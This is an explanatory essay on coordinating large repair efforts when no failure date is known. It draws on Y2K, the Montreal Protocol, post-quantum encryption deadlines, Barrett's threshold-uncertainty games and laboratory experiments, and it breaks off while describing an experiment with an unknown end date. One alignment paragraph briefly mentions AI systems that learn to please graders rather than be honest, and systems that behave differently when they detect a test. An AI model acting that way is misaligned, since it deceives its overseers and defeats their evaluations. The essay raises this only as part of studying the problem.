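# Mobilizing large remediation efforts without a hard deadline or known failure date

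## What a deadline does for a large repair effort

Some large repair efforts have a deadline, and others have none. The best-known case with a deadline is the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K. For decades programmers had saved storage space by writing the year with two digits, so that 97 stood for 1997. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide from the audit office of the US Congress, explained that such systems could not tell 2000 from 1900. Their date calculations could go wrong from the first minutes of January 1, 2000, and their owners could know that date years ahead. Antimicrobial resistance, in which bacteria and other microbes evolve to survive the drugs used against them, has no known failure date. Each course of antibiotics adds a little to the pressure on bacteria to evolve resistance, but nobody can name the day on which a common infection will become untreatable.

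As with antimicrobial resistance, nobody knows how much time is left to make advanced AI systems safe. Y2K is still a tempting model for this work because a great many independent organizations repaired their systems more or less on time. Whether the model applies depends on how much of that success was due to the fixed date, and on whether anything else can have the same effect.

### Terms

Remediation means finding and repairing a known class of faults or hazards across many separately owned systems. For Y2K, this involved searching old programs for date fields. John Koskinen, who led the US effort, recalled in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* that Social Security alone had over 50 million lines of code to check.

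A failure date is a date, set by the problem itself, on which unrepaired systems start to fail. For instance, software that counts the seconds since 1970 in a signed 32-bit number will run out of numbers on January 19, 2038. APNIC's *The last time* (2026) lists this among several such rollovers. Problems with a known failure date are dated problems, and the rest are undated.

An adopted deadline is a date that a government, the parties to a treaty, a company or a standards body chooses and can move. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1606/2002* (2002) required publicly traded companies to use international accounting standards in their consolidated accounts for financial years starting on or after January 1, 2005.

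A trigger is a condition that, when met, requires an agreed action. For example, during Y2K the White House budget office (OMB) required agencies to have a contingency plan for any critical system they reported as behind schedule in two consecutive quarters.

A failure date marks when scattered failures become widespread, but software breaks when it first handles a date beyond its limit, which can be years earlier. *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (Dodaro, 1998), GAO testimony to Congress, described a military supply system that had already deactivated 90,000 inventory items by mistake because of a wrong date calculation. *Y2038* (2020), a post on a Columbia University computer scientist's blog, gives a smaller example of a file dated 2103 that a Mac displayed as being from 1966. Attackers can also trigger a rollover early by feeding a device a false time.

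### The jobs of a date

A known failure date gives strangers a shared target that nobody has to negotiate. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a small body under United Nations auspices that linked national coordinators in over 170 countries, credited the "unyielding deadline" and the clear-cut nature of the problem with giving "clarity and urgency to the work". A shared target matters most when one owner's repair is worth little without another's. Airlines and airports worried that their own repairs would be irrelevant if the Federal Aviation Administration's systems were not ready, because planes could not take off. Without a known failure date, each institution can pick its own deadline. Ivezic (2026), in *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, counts 162 dates across 24 jurisdictions for replacing encryption that quantum computers may one day break.

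An immovable deadline also lets each owner schedule backwards from it. The GAO guide divided the work into awareness, assessment, renovation, validation and implementation, and set the end of renovation in late 1998 or early 1999 to leave enough time to test and install the repaired systems. OMB first set targets of December 1998 for renovation and November 1999 for implementation, then moved them to September 1998 and March 1999 because it judged that the original dates left little room for slippage. These interim targets were adopted deadlines, and agencies did not fully meet them. Nextgov/FCW's *Coming up short on Y2K* (1998) reported that the September date "slipped quietly past many federal agencies", and according to GAO, 92 percent of critical systems met the March goal, which was supposed to cover all of them. The schedule had included slack for such delays. By December 1999 the reported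 share of compliant systems had reached 99.9 percent, up from 21 percent in May 1997, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000).

A repair effort can be late only relative to an end date. By March 1998 the Air Force had spent over 45 percent of its available time on awareness and assessment, for which the consultancy Gartner recommended no more than about a quarter. Dodaro could give Congress that figure because the deadline fixed the total time available, which nobody knows when a problem has no date. OMB sorted agencies into three tiers by their progress, and a House subcommittee issued report cards, which the Department of Energy found got the attention of senior managers. Even with a deadline, somebody still had to measure progress honestly, and Dodaro pointed out that OMB relied mostly on what agencies reported about themselves, without consistent independent checks.

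A deadline also lets an official argue that next year's money will come too late. Congress provided $3.35 billion in contingent emergency funds in October 1998, about fifteen months before the rollover, and the Treasury Department said it could not have fixed some of its critical systems without them. The Y2K deadline justified taking resources from other projects as well. The Agriculture Department stopped technology purchases above $25,000 except for emergencies and Y2K work, and OMB made agencies' 1999 funding for other technology depend on their Y2K progress.

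People also knew when they could stop. The Cooperation Center scheduled its own closure for March 1, 2000, and the Senate's special Y2K committee disbanded on February 29, the leap day, which was the last date expected to cause trouble. Suspending a rule for two years is presumably easier than suspending it forever, and the government's personnel office let agencies rehire retirees for Y2K work without the usual cut in their pay or military pension. But the focused leadership ended too, and by September 2000 GAO was already regretting that the government had not kept it up. GAO hoped to apply the same leadership to computer-security problems, which were as bad as ever.

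A deadline does not make people start early. A congressional survey in 1996 found that only 9 of 24 federal agencies had a Y2K plan and only 7 had estimated the cost. In PMI's *Reflection on Y2K*, a project manager guesses that more than half of companies started at least a year later than they should have, and then had to squeeze the work in before a fixed finish date.

### What often comes with a date

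Officials who had lived through Y2K thought the deadline had made it comparatively easy. OMB told GAO that Y2K was much simpler than computer security because it was finite and had a fixed deadline. In Nextgov/FCW's *Lessons learned* (2000), Clay Hollister, chief information officer at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, called security "a much harder problem to manage than Y2K" because the nature, source and timing of the threat were all vague. The comparison is fair, but it cannot isolate the effect of the deadline because security also differs from Y2K in other ways. OMB itself noted that the technical threat to security kept changing and that security, unlike Y2K, needed long-term research.

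Owners of Y2K systems knew the fix, which was to convert dates to four-digit years or to replace or retire the system. The GAO guide called the problem massive and complex but "not technically challenging." Because so many programs needed the same repair, toolmakers could automate it, and the cost per line of code fell from an estimated one or two dollars in 1996 to a few cents, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center. The fix for 2038 is also known, a 64-bit counter, but SecurityWeek's *The Y2K38 Bug Is a Vulnerability, Not Just a Date Problem* describes millions of embedded devices, the small computers inside other equipment, that are difficult or impossible to update.

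People working on Y2K could also easily find out whether a system would fail by setting its clock forward. When the Defense Department rolled the date to 2000 on its Global Command and Control System, which gives commanders a common picture of the battlefield, the system failed the test. A test like this let doubting managers see for themselves a failure that had only been forecast. Because Y2K had both a fixed date and a test, it is hard to say which did more to persuade them.

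Organizations that neglected Y2K repairs also stood to bear much of the harm themselves. Anne Reed, chief information officer at the Agriculture Department, told Nextgov/FCW that the breakthrough came when people understood that programs would stop and that managers would answer for it. Where the losses fall elsewhere, owners have a reason to free-ride, leaving others to pay for a shared benefit. The Epochalypse Project, a volunteer effort to prepare for the 2038 rollover, lists among its difficulties that repair costs are local while the benefits are global, and that it is unclear who should pay for much free and open-source software. The 2038 problem therefore has a failure date known to the second but lacks some of the self-interest that motivated Y2K repairs. It would be a good test of how much a date achieves by itself, though the result is eleven years away.

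The table scores seven cases on these features. The last three columns are rough judgments. An undated problem counts as testable if anyone can check a single system or practice in advance. Alignment, in the last row, is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend.

| Case | Failure date | Adopted deadline | Known fix | Cheap test | Losses fall on the neglecter |
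|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 | January 1, 2000 | Interim targets in 1998 and 1999 | Yes | Yes, set the clock forward | Largely |
| Accounting standards | None | 2005, with some companies in 2007 | Yes | Yes, check the accounts against the standards | Only through enforcement |
| Year 2038 | January 19, 2038 | None common to all owners | Yes, but hard to install in many devices | Yes, with care | Partly |
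| Ozone depletion | None | Treaty dates for each group of chemicals | Partial at first | Partial | No |
| Antimicrobial resistance | None | Voluntary targets | Partial | Partial, for today's infections only | Mostly no |
| Quantum-safe encryption | Unknown | 2030, 2031 and 2035 in the US | Yes | Partial: shows old encryption, but not when it will break | Partly |
| AI alignment | Unknown | Some, from governments and companies | No | No reliable one | Mostly no |

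Politicians chose the deadline for the accounting switch and could postpone it for some companies, which nobody could have done for Y2K. The common division of cases into those with a hard deadline (Y2K, the accounting switch, 2038) and those without (ozone, resistance, AI) is therefore imprecise. No company's books would have stopped working on January 1, 2005. European heads of government chose 2005 at a summit in Lisbon in March 2000 as the deadline for a wider plan for financial services, and legislators then wrote the date into law. The same law let member states postpone the switch to 2007 for two groups of companies: those with only debt securities on the market, and those that also traded outside the Union and already used another set of internationally accepted standards.

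Ozone protection succeeded even though the ozone layer had no failure date, and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects it, created deadlines. Under the original text in UNEP's *Article 2*, the first limit, a freeze on consumption at the 1986 level, took effect on the first day of the seventh month after the treaty entered into force, so its date depended on ratification. A later text from UNEP fixed limits from July 1991. The schedule in SARDC's *Summary of Montreal Protocol Control Measures* lists the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons, the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of 1995 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing countries.

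In encryption, adopted deadlines are also standing in for a known failure date. The US National Security Agency is pressing operators of national security systems to move faster before a deadline on January 1, 2027, though officials say there is no immediate threat (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The US standards institute NIST will disallow quantum-vulnerable methods after 2035, with federal milestones in 2030 and 2031 (EconoTimes, 2026, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*). Agencies can schedule backwards from these dates too, and NIST has published advice on which systems to convert first (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). An adopted deadline can therefore serve several of the purposes of a failure date, as long as people believe it won't be moved.

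### Alignment and AI timelines

Alignment scores worst in the table. Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing their behavior line by line. They adjust the many numbers in a neural network using text and other data, then adjust them further so that the system produces more of the outputs graders prefer. An honest system and one that has merely learned what graders approve of can score equally well during training, and the difference may show only later, when the system works for long stretches on tasks people cannot easily check. Researchers have partial methods for preventing this but no general fix. Their tests may also be unreliable, because a system that detects a test may behave differently during it. A developer that neglects this work could harm people who had no say in it.

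An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing most office work unaided. Careful forecasters give a probability distribution. With invented figures, a forecast might give a 10 percent chance of reaching that level by 2028, a 50 percent chance by 2033, and a 20 percent chance of reaching it some time after 2050. A planner who treated 2033 as the deadline would then have an even chance of finishing too late. Reaching the stated ability is also not itself a failure, because the danger depends on how well alignment works by then, and forecasters disagree about which level of ability matters. AI developers' decisions can also bring the date closer or push it back, whereas the Y2K deadline of January 1, 2000 was fixed.

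## Models of why a known target coordinates and an unknown one does not

Economists have studied shared targets mostly through climate change, where the target is an amount of pollution to cut rather than a date. Scott Barrett of Columbia University found that whether each country does its part out of self-interest or waits for the others to pay depends on how precisely everyone knows the target.

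### Two games

Lecture slides from LSE (2012) present Barrett's starting point as a game for ten players. Each has £31 and can spend some of it on machines that benefit everyone: up to ten cheap ones at 10p each and up to ten expensive ones at £1 each. Every machine pays 5p to every player, whoever bought it, so a cheap machine earns the group 50p but returns only 5p to its buyer. If all ten players buy all their cheap machines, each ends up with £35, against £31 if nobody buys any. A player who buys none while the other nine buy ten each ends up with £35.50. The game is a prisoners' dilemma, because buying nothing is each player's best choice whatever the others do, but they all end up poorer if everyone buys nothing.

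Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, used the same game, with payoffs in euros, and added a disaster. Every player loses €15 unless the group buys at least 150 machines. Only 100 cheap machines are available, so the group also needs 50 expensive ones. If everyone buys 15, each player ends up with €32.50. If one player instead buys none, that player saves €6 on machines but loses €0.75 of shared benefits and €15 from the disaster, and ends up with €22.75.

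Contributing is now the best reply to others who contribute. Everyone contributing is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own. The game also has a bad equilibrium, in which nobody buys anything. If nobody else buys, a single player can add at most 20 machines to a target of 150, so buying nothing is the best reply and everyone ends up with €16. Games with a good and a bad equilibrium like these are called coordination games. The players need confidence in one another more than they need enforcement, and an agreement can provide that confidence because nobody gains by breaking it.

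A known target does not always produce a coordination game. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) gives an example with 20 countries, rising costs and a known required total cut of 600. Averting the disaster is worth the cost to the group once the loss per country reaches 50, but countries acting out of self-interest avert it only once the loss reaches about 421. Between those figures, every country wants the disaster averted but would rather let the others make the cuts. The gap exists only because cutting pollution also has benefits besides averting the disaster, and a country that drops out still receives those benefits from the others' cuts.

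### When the required amount is uncertain

Suppose that nobody knows the required amount, only that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between a minimum, Qmin, and a maximum, Qmax. Suppose also that the players have agreed to share out Qmax equally, which makes them completely safe. One player considers giving one unit less. That unit would have cost cB, the price of an expensive machine, and paid back b to its buyer, so leaving it out saves cB − b. The total is now one unit short of complete safety, which raises the chance of disaster by 1/(Qmax − Qmin). If the disaster costs each player X, the player's expected loss rises by X/(Qmax − Qmin). Keeping the agreement is in the player's interest only if the added loss is at least as large as the saving:

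X/(Qmax − Qmin) ≥ cB − b, or equivalently Qmax − Qmin ≤ X/(cB − b).

In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, X is 15, cB is 1 and b is 0.05, so the widest range at which self-interest can sustain the agreement is 15/0.95, or about 15.8. If the required amount lies between 145 and 155, a range of 10, skipping a unit saves €0.95 but adds €1.50 to the expected loss, and the agreement holds. If it lies between 140 and 160, the added loss is only €0.75, less than the saving, and the agreement fails completely. No expensive unit is ever worth its price to the buyer, and the cheap units total only 100, too few to affect the chance of disaster, so nobody has a reason to buy those either.

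If the required amount could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional expensive machine costs the group 50 cents after counting the shared benefits, and reduces the players' combined expected loss by €1.50. The group would therefore do best to buy all 200, more than the 150 it would need if the amount were known, but each player does best individually by buying none. As Barrett put it, uncertainty about the required amount can make countries want to do more but cause them to do less.

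The limit is sharp, so a modest improvement in knowledge may achieve nothing. The predicted outcome is still failure when the range narrows from 100 to 20, but success becomes possible when it narrows to 15. Barrett and Dannenberg were therefore cautious about early-warning signals of climate tipping points, which can fail altogether or remain too imprecise, and tend to arrive when little time is left to act.

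### Uncertain harm

Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect in this model. If the loss is equally likely to be €5 or €25, its expected value is still €15, and falling one unit short of a known threshold of 150 still makes the loss certain. Players are tempted to contribute less only when a shortfall might turn out to be harmless. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) also found that uncertainty about the loss made no difference to how laboratory groups behaved.

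Barrett gives Y2K as an example of a known threshold with unknown consequences. System owners did not need to agree on whether January 2000 would bring a nuisance or a collapse, as long as the damage they expected was large compared with the cost of repair. The theory holds either way, whether the repairs prevented a crisis or people had exaggerated the danger.

The size of the expected loss still matters. If the disaster cost each player €95 instead of €15, even a range of 100 would satisfy the condition. Barrett also discusses a result by the economist Martin Weitzman, in which the worst outcomes are so terrible that each country would put its economy on a "climate war" footing whatever the others did. Barrett's players care only about average losses, so they do not behave that way.

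This qualification matters for AI. A developer who expects misaligned AI to kill everyone has a very large X and might keep a safety agreement even when it is very uncertain how much work is needed, while one who thinks that outcome very unlikely has a small X and might not. The model gives every player the same X, so it cannot represent this disagreement, which seems to be one of the main obstacles in practice.

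Other assumptions favor coordination. The range has a definite top, so the players can agree on a total at which they are certainly safe. Most other probability distributions have no such total. The players are also identical and can all afford their share. However, the prediction that contributions fall to zero depends on a constant price for each kind of machine. In Barrett's version with rising costs, the first units are cheap enough that every country cuts its emissions a little for its own benefit.

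The model also adds contributions together, so one player's large contribution can make up for another's small one. This fits carbon dioxide emissions, but it fits AI alignment less well if one carelessly built system can do the damage by itself, because other developers' extra work would not compensate for it.

When the range of possible thresholds is too wide, something else has to punish free-riding, as trade restrictions did in the ozone treaty. Barrett jokingly suggests a Doomsday Machine that would set off a catastrophe at a specified concentration of greenhouse gases. An adopted deadline with an automatic penalty would be a milder version. It would attach a guaranteed loss to a threshold that people chose, because nobody can find the natural one.

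### Paying to find out

Players might instead pay to learn the required amount, for instance by funding research. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) models this choice in a population of 100 who play in groups of eight. Contributing costs a tenth of a player's wealth. Each group needs a certain number of contributors, from zero to eight. If it has too few, everyone in it loses their wealth with a given probability, called the risk. Some players always contribute and some never do. Others pay to learn the exact number, and either contribute only if it is at least four or contribute only if it is below four. Players tend to copy others who earn more, and occasionally try a strategy at random, rather than calculating which is best.

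When the information cost 1 percent of a player's wealth, roughly 30 to 50 percent of players bought it, and groups succeeded more often than they did without it at almost every level of risk. When it cost 10 percent, the same as contributing, few players bought it, and offering it made groups less successful.

Buying information at the higher price is never worth it. A contribution makes a difference only when the group would otherwise be exactly one contributor short. If r is the risk, P the chance of being exactly one short and c the cost of contributing, all as fractions, then contributing gains a player r × P − c as a share of wealth. A player who learns the required number can better estimate P, but this is useful only if it changes the decision whether to contribute.

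A player who would otherwise always contribute can use the information to skip pointless contributions, which saves at most c. A player who would otherwise never contribute can use it to contribute only when contributing is worthwhile. The average gain from those cases cannot exceed the average loss from contributing in all the others, because otherwise the player would have done better to contribute every time, even without the information. That loss is also at most c. In an invented example, contributing costs €10 and brings a net gain of €17 in half of all cases and a net loss of €10 in the other half. A player who always contributes gains €3.50 on average. A player who knows which case it is gains €8.50 on average, so the information is worth €5.

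This limit applies only to the buyer's private benefit, and the group can gain much more. In the model, players who bought information used it poorly. They compared the required number with four instead of considering whether their own contribution was likely to be decisive, and they earned less than the best fixed strategy would have, even before subtracting the price of the information. Yet many of the successful groups would have failed without these players' combined contributions. The case for public funding of such research is therefore stronger than any one player's willingness to pay would suggest.

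When one buyer's knowledge reaches the whole group, cooperation emerges at lower levels of risk, because a single informed member can coordinate everyone willing to act on the target. Sharing also creates a second kind of free-riding, in which players rely on others to buy the information. At low risk, buyers earn less than these free-riders, and everyone would prefer that someone else pay. At higher risk, buyers can earn more, because free-riders sometimes find that nobody has bought the information.

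Fernández Domingos and colleagues also let the information spread through a network and tested the effect of false reports. Random errors did little harm because overestimates and underestimates roughly offset each other, but reports that no contributors were needed did much more harm. In one setting where the required number was likely to be high, 20 sources of this message cut the success rate from 81 to 12 percent. Twenty players who never contributed and sent no message cut it to 41 percent, so much of the damage came from the message itself. The false message reached 35 percent of players where buyers made up less than 5 percent of the population, and 6 percent where buyers exceeded 15 percent. Success recovered after the false sources left, although players in the model never learn to distrust a source.

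No amount of research funding can currently establish exactly how much work would make advanced AI safe, and assuming that it can is the most generous assumption. At best, research would narrow the range of estimates, which may still be too wide for coordination under Barrett's condition.

### Deadlines in teams

The players in Barrett's model choose once and cannot delay. In other economists' models of teams that work over time, a deadline can reduce free-riding.

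In *Collaborating* (2011), Bonatti and Hörner studied partners who cannot observe one another's effort and do not know how long their project will take or whether it will succeed. Each has a reason to hope that someone else will make the breakthrough, so they work less and later, and the expected delay grows with team size. Their effort dwindles as time passes without success, but it never stops. A deadline helps because work left for later may then never get done. Closer monitoring does not necessarily help.

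In *Delay and Deadlines*, Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2012) also let partners keep quiet about success. Two partners each try for a breakthrough, and either can end the project at any time and collect its value for both. The first breakthrough is worth more than the second. Each week of delay reduces each partner's payoff by a fixed amount.

While the deadline is far away, each partner works only at the pace that leaves the other indifferent between working now and working later. That pace is the cost of a week's delay divided by the cost of a week's full-time work. If delay costs 2 a week and full-time work costs 10, both partners work at a fifth of full pace. Near the deadline they work harder, because they may reach it with nothing.

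However, a partner who has already succeeded now has a reason to hide it, because the other would stop working if they knew, and might otherwise make a second breakthrough. Both partners may then succeed, stop working, and wait for each other until the deadline.

A badly chosen deadline therefore does harm. If it is too early, the partners work as hard as they can but have too little time to find anything. If it is somewhat too late, they spread the same total effort over a longer period, and the delay leaves everyone worse off. Tightening a deadline can also postpone the expected finish. Partners use a breakthrough immediately when plenty of time is left but conceal it when less time remains, and a tighter deadline replaces some of the first period with the second. Campbell and colleagues found that there is a single best length, but choosing it requires knowing how costly and how productive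 the partners' work is, and how much each breakthrough is worth.

Partners can conceal a breakthrough only if it is private. When everyone sees a success immediately, the team uses it at once, but partners free-ride more beforehand. With the best deadline, the gain from harder work outweighs the loss from secrecy. If the deadline is too short, partners may be better off seeing each other's results. AI companies could reasonably worry about this if a rushed deadline gave safety researchers a motive to withhold results that others could use.

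*Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines* (Külpmann, 2025) models a team with an unknown amount of work and a known deadline. The team receives a payoff if its total effort reaches the unknown target by the deadline. Effort is always lower than would be best for the team, but it does not collapse as it does in Barrett's game. Working slowly is only a slight burden in this model, so every partner does something. Effort also always rises just before the deadline. This would happen even in a perfectly cooperative team, so it is not evidence of free-riding.

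Külpmann's partners have a reason to start early if each unsuccessful month makes the next month's work more likely to finish the job. They become discouraged if an unsuccessful month suggests that the job is harder than they thought, or impossible. Y2K was mostly the first kind of project, because every repaired program left fewer to repair. Alignment research could be either kind, and its researchers disagree about which.

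*Procrastination in teams and contract design* (Weinschenk, 2016) found that a deadline does not help teams whose partners can adjust their effort often and write the best possible contracts, which may treat partners differently. Rival AI companies and governments have no such contract, so a deadline might help them more than it would a well-run firm, but they would also find it harder to enforce. In all these models, the deadline ends the project and cannot be extended.

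### Not knowing how much and not knowing when

Barrett considers uncertainty about how much work is enough, while the uncertainty in an AI timeline is about when the work must be finished. A problem can have either kind of uncertainty without the other.

| | Date known | Date unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Required amount roughly known** | Year 2000 | Quantum-safe encryption |
| **Required amount unknown** | Külpmann's team project | AI alignment, antimicrobial resistance |

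Owners of Y2K systems could count the repairs that remained and knew when unrepaired systems would fail. Organizations replacing their encryption can also count the remaining repairs, but they don't know when the old encryption will fail. Developers working on AI alignment don't know how many repairs they need or when a failure would occur.

Barrett's model does not include time, but its arithmetic can be applied to deadlines by analogy. Suppose that missing a failure date costs an owner €1,000. If the date is known, finishing a month late costs the full €1,000. If the date is equally likely to fall in any of the next 100 months, delaying completion by a month adds one percentage point to the chance of being late, or €10 in expected loss. Delay is then attractive in any month when it saves more than €10. This example does not involve free-riding, because the owner bears the whole loss. The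 owner is planning against a hazard rate, and a sensible owner may still decide to start now.

Better forecasts and better safety research therefore solve different problems. If every developer knew that dangerous AI would arrive on a particular day in 2033, they could plan backwards from that date, but they would not know how much alignment work to finish by then, so each could hope that its own last and most expensive piece of work would prove unnecessary. If they knew exactly what work would suffice but had no date, they could divide it up and track what remained, though each would still be tempted to put it off. The required amount may also depend on the date, if later and more capable systems are harder to align.

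The two kinds of uncertainty may have opposite effects on cooperation. In their review of earlier research, Fernández Domingos and colleagues report that not knowing the required amount generally hurts cooperation, while not knowing the timing has sometimes helped.

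## Laboratory experiments on unknown targets, unknown dates and deadlines

Researchers have tested the effects of unknown targets and unknown dates by giving groups of strangers real money and asking them to contribute enough of it to avert a simulated disaster. Unlike case histories such as Y2K, these experiments let researchers tell some groups the required amount and hide it from others while keeping everything else the same.

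### An unknown required amount

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, cooperation was almost certain when groups knew the required amount and collapsed when they did not. That result did not show how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. Barrett and Dannenberg ran their 2014 experiment to look for the point where their model predicted cooperation would collapse, which was when the possible required amounts spanned a range of 15.8.

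They recruited 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and had ten groups of ten play each of five versions of the game. Poker chips represented the machines. Each student had €11 to spend on chips and another €20 that they could lose but not spend, so nobody could lose their own money. After five practice rounds with changing partners, each group played once for real. Players made nonbinding proposals for the group's total and nonbinding pledges of their own, and saw one another's before deciding what to give. A computerized spinning wheel then picked the required amount from the announced range.

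| Required amount | Groups that averted the disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None for certain; one group cut the risk by 7% | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between a range of 10 and a range of 20, as the model had predicted. Each of the two narrow versions differed significantly from each of the three wide ones (p < 0.01). The two narrow versions did not differ significantly from each other, but ten groups per version are too few to rule out harm from a small range, and the drop from eight groups with complete safety to four could be real.

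The model was less accurate about how much people give when cooperation fails. It predicted that they would give nothing, but players gave something in all three wide-range versions. With the widest range, most gave either nothing or ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply, and these contributions did nothing to reduce the chance of disaster.

The pledges are perhaps the most useful result for anyone judging voluntary commitments. In a questionnaire after the game, players with a narrow range mostly said they had pledged what they intended to give, while players with a wide range said they had mainly used their pledges to get others to contribute. All the players came from the same pool of students and were randomly assigned to a version of the game, so the broken pledges reflect the incentives rather than unusually dishonest people.

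### Unknown odds

Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew that every amount in the range was equally likely to be the threshold. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, withheld this information from some groups. Their 180 Magdeburg students played in groups of six, and each started with €40 and could give €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90 percent of what they had left.

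Ten groups knew that the required amount was €120. Another ten knew that it was equally likely to be any of 13 amounts from €0 to €240. The last ten knew the 13 amounts but not the odds. Before their game, one student in another room had distributed 52 balls among the amounts however they liked, without knowing the purpose. A draw from those balls later set the required amount, and even the experimenters did not know the odds in advance.

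All ten groups that knew the amount reached it, and seven of them gave exactly €120. Contributions averaged €121 in these groups, €101 in groups with known odds, and €83 in groups with unknown odds. Two of the ten groups with known odds gave at least €120, and none of the groups with unknown odds did.

Both kinds of uncertainty lowered contributions by a statistically significant amount compared with certainty. The evidence that unknown odds are worse than known odds is weaker. When Dannenberg and colleagues accounted for each group's opening proposals and first-round contributions, the remaining difference was not significant. Other experiments have also produced mixed results, according to the literature review in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*.

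The €101 was roughly the best total for these groups collectively, because the more people give in this game, the less they have left to protect. With known odds, the best total for the group as a whole was only €100, which averts the disaster 46 percent of the time. Purely selfish players would have stopped at €40 or less. Uncertainty hurt these groups because it made full protection cost more than it was worth. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, full protection was well worth the cost, but groups with a wide range still didn't pay for it.

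First-round contributions predicted later contributions better than proposals did. Their correlation with later contributions was 0.72 with known odds and 0.78 with unknown odds. For proposals, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.24, and neither was statistically significant. The least generous group in the experiment gave €6 in the first round and €26 in total. The most generous group with unknown odds gave €14 in the first round and €118 in total.

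Early contributions seem to influence people, at least by discouraging them when they are low. Afterwards, 40 percent of players with unknown odds said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 3 percent of those who knew the amount. A good start may also have been a sign that the group had generous members.

### Warnings halfway through

If a narrower range restores cooperation, new information might help a group that has started badly. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* with 240 people from the University of Western Australia. They used nearly the same ten-round game, with ten groups of six in each of four versions. In one version, the players knew that the required amount was $120. In the other three, it could be anything from $0 to $240. After round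 five, groups in one of these three versions unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed to $84 to $156, and groups in another learned that it had narrowed to $108 to $132.

The vaguer warning had no significant effect. The precise one raised contributions in the second half to about the level of groups that had known the amount from the start, and this increase was clearly significant (p = 0.002; chance alone would produce a difference this large about twice in a thousand tries). It is less clear whether the precise warning saved more groups. Seven of the ten groups that received it gave at least $120, compared with three of the ten without any warning, but with so few groups this difference could easily be luck (p = 0.18). Each group's chance of averting the disaster, given what it had contributed, rose from 42 to 61 percent on average, which was not significant either (p = 0.16).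 Hurlstone and colleagues thought that a larger sample would probably have confirmed the improvement.

Even the groups with the precise warning gave only $124 on average, just above the middle of the new range. They needed $132, or $22 from each player instead of $20, to be certain of averting the disaster, and only two groups in ten gave that much. The groups treated the expected value as the target, much as a planner might treat the median of an AI timeline as the deadline.

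Uncertainty was less harmful here than in Barrett and Dannenberg's single-round game, where groups with the widest range had almost no chance. Repeated rounds may help because players can respond to what others have given rather than rely on pledges. This is only a likely explanation, because the two games also differ in other ways.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026), in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, tested how groups respond to a warning that the required amount is higher than they thought. They recruited 750 adults, with an average age of 40, on the online platform Prolific and ran six versions of the experiment, each with 25 groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens, worth 50 pence each. Two versions had a low required amount, either exactly 100 tokens or anywhere from 50 to 150. Two had a high required amount, either exactly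 150 or anywhere from 100 to 200. In the last two versions, groups started with the range of 50 to 150 and learned after round five that the amount was actually between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155.

Both warnings made people give much more in the second half. Yet only 28 percent of groups with the vaguer warning and 36 percent with the more precise one reached 150 tokens. Neither rate differed significantly from the 28 percent among groups that had faced the high, uncertain amount from the beginning. The rules of the game partly explain why so few groups reached 150. A group on course for 100 tokens had 50 at the halfway point. The five players could give at most 20 tokens a round between them, so to reach 150 every player had to give the maximum in every remaining round.

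The more precise warning may have helped with the original goal. All 25 groups that received it gave at least 100 tokens, compared with 20 of the 25 groups that had the same starting range but no warning. The difference was borderline significant.

Every group reached the target when it was known to be exactly 100, but only 64 percent did when it was known to be exactly 150. If players share the cost equally, each keeps 20 tokens after meeting the target of 100 and 10 after meeting the target of 150. A player who gives nothing and lets the disaster happen keeps 4. Knowing the target may do little to make groups cooperate when meeting it costs nearly as much as missing it.

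At the lower amount, uncertainty had no significant effect on how much groups gave (p = 0.29). Hurlstone and colleagues attribute this to their 100-token range, which was narrower than the ranges in earlier repeated games. The result also shows that even fairly wide uncertainty does not always make cooperation collapse.

Interim targets can also influence a group partway through. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which some groups had to reach an intermediate amount by the middle of the game. Contributions in these groups rose until then, dropped sharply and later recovered. The groups were modestly more likely to reach the final amount, which was known from the start. This provides some support for interim targets like those OMB set for Y2K, but only where everyone knows the final goal.

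### An unknown end date

In all of these games, the players knew when the last round would be. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) did the reverse in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, announcing the required amount but hiding the end date. Their 246 participants, mostly students at two universities in Brussels, played in 41 groups of six and could not communicate. Each player had 40 units of play money, exchangeable for euros, and the group had to collect 120. If it fell short, everyone faced a 90 percent chance of losing whatever they had left.

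Twelve groups knew that the game would last ten rounds. For 14 groups, it lasted at least eight rounds, and a virtual die gave it a one-in-three chance of ending after the eighth round and each later one. For the other 15, it lasted at least six rounds, with a one-in-five chance of ending after the sixth round and each later one. All the players knew these rules and knew that the average length was ten rounds in every version.

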